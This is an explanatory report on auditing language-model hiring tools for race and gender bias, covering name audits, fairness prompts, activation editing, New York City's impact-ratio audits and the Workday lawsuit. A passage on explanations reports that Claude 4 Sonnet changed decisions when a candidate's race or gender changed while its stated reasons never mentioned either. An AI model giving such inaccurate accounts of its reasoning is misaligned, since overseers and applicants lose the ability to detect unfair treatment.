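Testing two axes at once is easier with invented applicants than with real ones, because a tester can create as many as the budget allows. If the design is balanced, adding a second axis doesn't weaken the test of the first. In an audit with 8,000 prompts, 4,000 can use Black names and 4,000 White names whether or not half the names in each group are women's. Only the estimates for combinations become less precise, and testers can offset some of that by giving every group the same résumés, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

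An, Huang and colleagues checked their result by drawing a random 20% of their résumés 500 times. Black women's advantage over White men exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of the draws. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a few odd résumés. But every draw used names from the same lists, so other names could produce a different result.

Auditors can limit false alarms by choosing a few combinations in advance, based on which groups face discrimination where the system will operate. These might be caste and gender in India, or ethnicity and gender in Singapore. Auditors can also search for patterns in one half of the data and check whether they hold in the other half, which lets them find unexpected problems without trusting every chance result.

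With real applicants, a small group may simply not have enough members. Statisticians often deal with this by partial pooling, which combines a group's own result with what the separate axes predict for it:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group's result} + (1 - w) \times \text{prediction}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is how far groups typically depart from the prediction, and $SE$ is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose 40 Black women apply and their approval rate is ten points below the prediction. With so few people, the standard error is about eight points. If groups typically depart from the prediction by four points, $w$ is 0.2, and the pooled estimate puts Black women only two points below the prediction.

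The pooled estimate is usually a better guess than ten points, because an extreme result in a small group is typically partly luck. But if the model really does approve Black women ten points less often, pooling will hide most of that gap until many more of them have applied, so an auditor should publish the original result and the group's size beside the pooled estimate.

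## Which remedies work, and what do required audits check?

Removing names from résumés doesn't fully hide a candidate's background. Telling a model not to discriminate works in simple tests but often fails in realistic ones. Editing the model's representation of race and gender has worked best so far, but it requires access to the model's internals. The audits that New York City requires instead compare how often real applicants from different groups pass.

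### Removing names

Deleting the name from a résumé stops a model from reacting to it, and simple software can do this. The remedy fails if the rest of the résumé reveals the applicant's racial or cultural background.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* found that models could identify a candidate's ethnicity from just the languages the candidate listed. An employer could delete that line as well. But the researchers always removed the languages last, so they never tested whether models could still identify ethnicity from the other details.

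For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, each listing English as the only language. They then varied a short section on community work, activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, and the full set had 620 résumés, including 20 without cues.

Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right with the strongest cues, but their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% with the faintest ones. The average depends on how strong the researchers made the cues, so it doesn't measure how often real résumés reveal a person's background. The results do show that deleting a few fields isn't enough when the remaining text contains clear cues.

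A model that can identify a candidate's background won't necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao had models score résumés from 0 to 100 and found that any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points. The shortlisting decisions were less informative because most models advanced every candidate.

The Singapore study did find unequal outcomes. In four models it tested with résumés that differed only in the stated language, the Chinese-associated version won most often. The researchers excluded job ads that required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as a useful skill, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

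A résumé written by a language model can also reveal gender through word choice. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 real, anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had several models write a German résumé for each combination. They then deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*.

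A simple statistical program could still reliably tell whether a résumé had started with a man's or a woman's name. The models had worded the same things slightly differently, even when they used gender-neutral words. The program was much worse at telling German names from Turkish ones. However, it had been trained for this task, and the study didn't test whether a screening model would use the same signals.

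Deleting names is still an easy way to stop the most direct form of unequal treatment, but its effect depends on the model. Most of the later models in the fourteen-model hiring audit slightly favored Black names, so deleting names would remove an advantage for Black applicants rather than a penalty.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

An employer can also add an instruction to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favoring and penalizing historically disadvantaged groups.

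With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same instructions. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

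Across the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, and every clear gap favored Black candidates over White ones or women over men. This fits the overcorrection hypothesis but doesn't show which part of training is responsible. The wording of a job ad can change how models treat race, but Meta's language about diversity doesn't explain this result, because the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

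Twelve points is the top of the range, not a typical result. The largest racial gap in the fourteen-model audit, whose prompts didn't describe the companies, was 3 points. Karvonen and Marks used only information technology résumés, and their prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Their results are strong evidence that a model that passes a test with a simple prompt can still treat applicants unfairly with a longer one, but weak evidence of how large the gap is at any particular employer.

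Asking the model to explain its decision doesn't reliably help either. In Karvonen and Marks's test, a brief explanation before the answer removed the racial gap when the prompt included Meta's details, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the Singapore study, explanations slightly increased the average difference between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of the 18 models improved.

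The models' explanations are also a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams for her long experience and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

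Models seem to have more trouble ignoring information than using it, and instructions can work better when the model is supposed to use a person's background. For example, telling models to work out a user's country before answering corrected many of their measurement units.

### Editing the model's internal representation

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so moving an activation along that direction makes the concept more or less present. Karvonen and Marks used this to hide race and gender from the model while it read a résumé. For race, the edit works as follows at each layer:

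1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about White people and about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_W$ and $r_B$.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that numbers that always vary a lot don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the race direction, $u$.
3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along that direction:

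$$b = \frac{r_W \cdot u + r_B \cdot u}{2}$$

4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the White average is at 3 along the race direction and the Black average is at 1, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 up by 0.9, so both end up at 2 and are otherwise unchanged. The model can no longer use this direction to tell the candidates apart, although it could still use traces of race in other directions. The researchers made the same edit for gender.

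They moved activations to the midpoint because a simpler edit, which set the race and gender components to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In the four open-weight models the researchers edited, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only cue was membership in a college alumni group. Without the edit, the models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using different texts, so this result is good evidence that the edit affects more than the models' reaction to particular names.

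To check for damage, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared how many candidates each model accepted before and after the edit:

| Model | MMLU score | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
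| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point increase in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Closing a 12-point racial gap by accepting more White candidates would raise the overall rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap could add another 6. The edit therefore seems to have also made this model more lenient in general, and an employer would need to check the pass mark again after such an edit.

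An employer that uses GPT or Claude through a commercial service can't make this edit, because only the developer can change the model's activations. The edit also covers only the groups someone has looked for, which here are race (Black and White) and gender (men and women). An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias in two smaller models but didn't transfer well to new prompts. The method is promising, but it needs testing on current models and other groups.

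### What New York City's audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's 2023 notice adopting the rules, an employer can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The rules took effect in July 2023.

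The audit compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the tool advances. Its main result is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool gives scores rather than decisions, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

Suppose 400 White and 200 Black people apply, and the tool advances 160 and 60 of them. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/40 = 0.75. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

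Unlike the paired candidates in a name audit, real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications. The two kinds of audit can therefore disagree in either direction:

- A tool advances everyone who has a certain license, which 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants hold. The impact ratio is 0.75, but changing the names changes nothing, so a name audit finds no gap.
- In another applicant pool, 40% of White and 50% of Black applicants are qualified. The tool advances all the qualified White applicants but rejects one in five qualified Black applicants because of their names. Both selection rates are 40% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1, but a name audit would find the discrimination.

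One of the public comments New York City published on its draft rules objected that an audit based only on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. The objection is fair if the ratio is meant to measure unequal treatment. But American law also restricts neutral requirements that disproportionately exclude one group (disparate impact) unless they are relevant to the job. If the job doesn't need the license, the first tool may be unlawful even though it ignores names.

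The four-fifths rule can also miss differences that name audits detect easily. The large employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment would pass with a ratio of 0.92. All fourteen models in Gao and colleagues' audit would also pass, and the lowest ratio, about 0.93, is for White names in Llama-3.1-8B. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study would fail with a ratio of 0.67.

The format of the question can also produce a failing ratio when there is little evidence of bias. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between versions of a résumé, the minority versions had a ratio of 0.39 compared with the Anglo ones. Because every forced choice counts as a win for one version and a loss for the other, the ratio falls that low if the Anglo version wins 72% of the time. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties.

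New York's audits must cover combinations of sex and race or ethnicity as well as each separately, CIO Dive reports, which avoids one weakness of many name audits. But they use the federal government's categories, so they wouldn't detect bias by caste or between people from different Asian countries.

### How pooling jobs hides gaps

The rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and they don't require a separate result for each job. A large study of real applications suggests that this can hide most of the bias.

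Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports results for 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to 150 employers. One vendor's software marked each applicant as "recommend" or "do not recommend". The results show how much the method of auditing matters, but they don't show how a language model would treat these applicants, because the software didn't converse or write text as a chatbot does.

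When the researchers pooled all the recommendations, the tool passed the four-fifths rule. When they checked each of about 1,700 job postings separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the tool failed the rule for their group. If the tool had recommended these groups as often as the most favored group, 40,000 more applications would have advanced.

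The article explains the difference with warehouse and finance jobs. Here is that example with invented numbers:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |

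The pooled ratio looks perfect, but a Black applicant for a finance job is half as likely to get a recommendation as a White one. A warehouse job is no compensation to someone who applied to a bank. (White applicants for the warehouse jobs have a ratio of 0.67, which the pooled figure hides too.)

Pooling can even hide a disadvantage that exists in every job. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black warehouse applicants, and 40% of White and 30% of Black finance applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the warehouse and 800 of 1,000 White applicants choose finance, the tool recommends 54% of Black applicants overall and 48% of White ones. Black applicants seem to do better only because more of them applied for the job where the tool recommends a larger share of applicants.

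Breaking the data down by job makes the groups smaller, and a small group can fail the four-fifths rule by chance. The study had about 2,400 applications per posting on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could account for some individual postings. The article describes the failures as discrimination, but the data alone don't establish that, because the applicants for a job may have differed in relevant ways. A name audit of the same tool, or a comparison of equally qualified applicants, could help settle the question.

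The researchers also found that some people were rejected everywhere they applied. This is a particular risk when many employers rely on one vendor, and an audit of a single employer can't detect it.

### The Workday case and the EU's rules

The main American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in 2023. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged people because of characteristics such as race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the tools did.

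On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims against Workday to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can face claims under California law because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. It can be liable for its own part in the screening, even if the employer makes the final decision. The judge dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it, without deciding whether the claim was true.

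The applicants have since asked to sue on behalf of much larger groups, and the hearing is set for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses and configures its own tools.

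If a tool's effects vary from job to job, as in the Stanford study, it is harder to treat millions of applicants as victims of one practice.

Outsiders may not learn what Workday's own tests found. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. Federal agencies are less likely to investigate such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered them to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order doesn't prevent private lawsuits like the one against Workday.

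The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates hiring systems before anyone has to sue. It classes them as high-risk, and Gao and colleagues note that this means they need conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or a name audit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them to December 2027. Existing European laws against discrimination in hiring apply in the meantime, whether or not an employer uses software.
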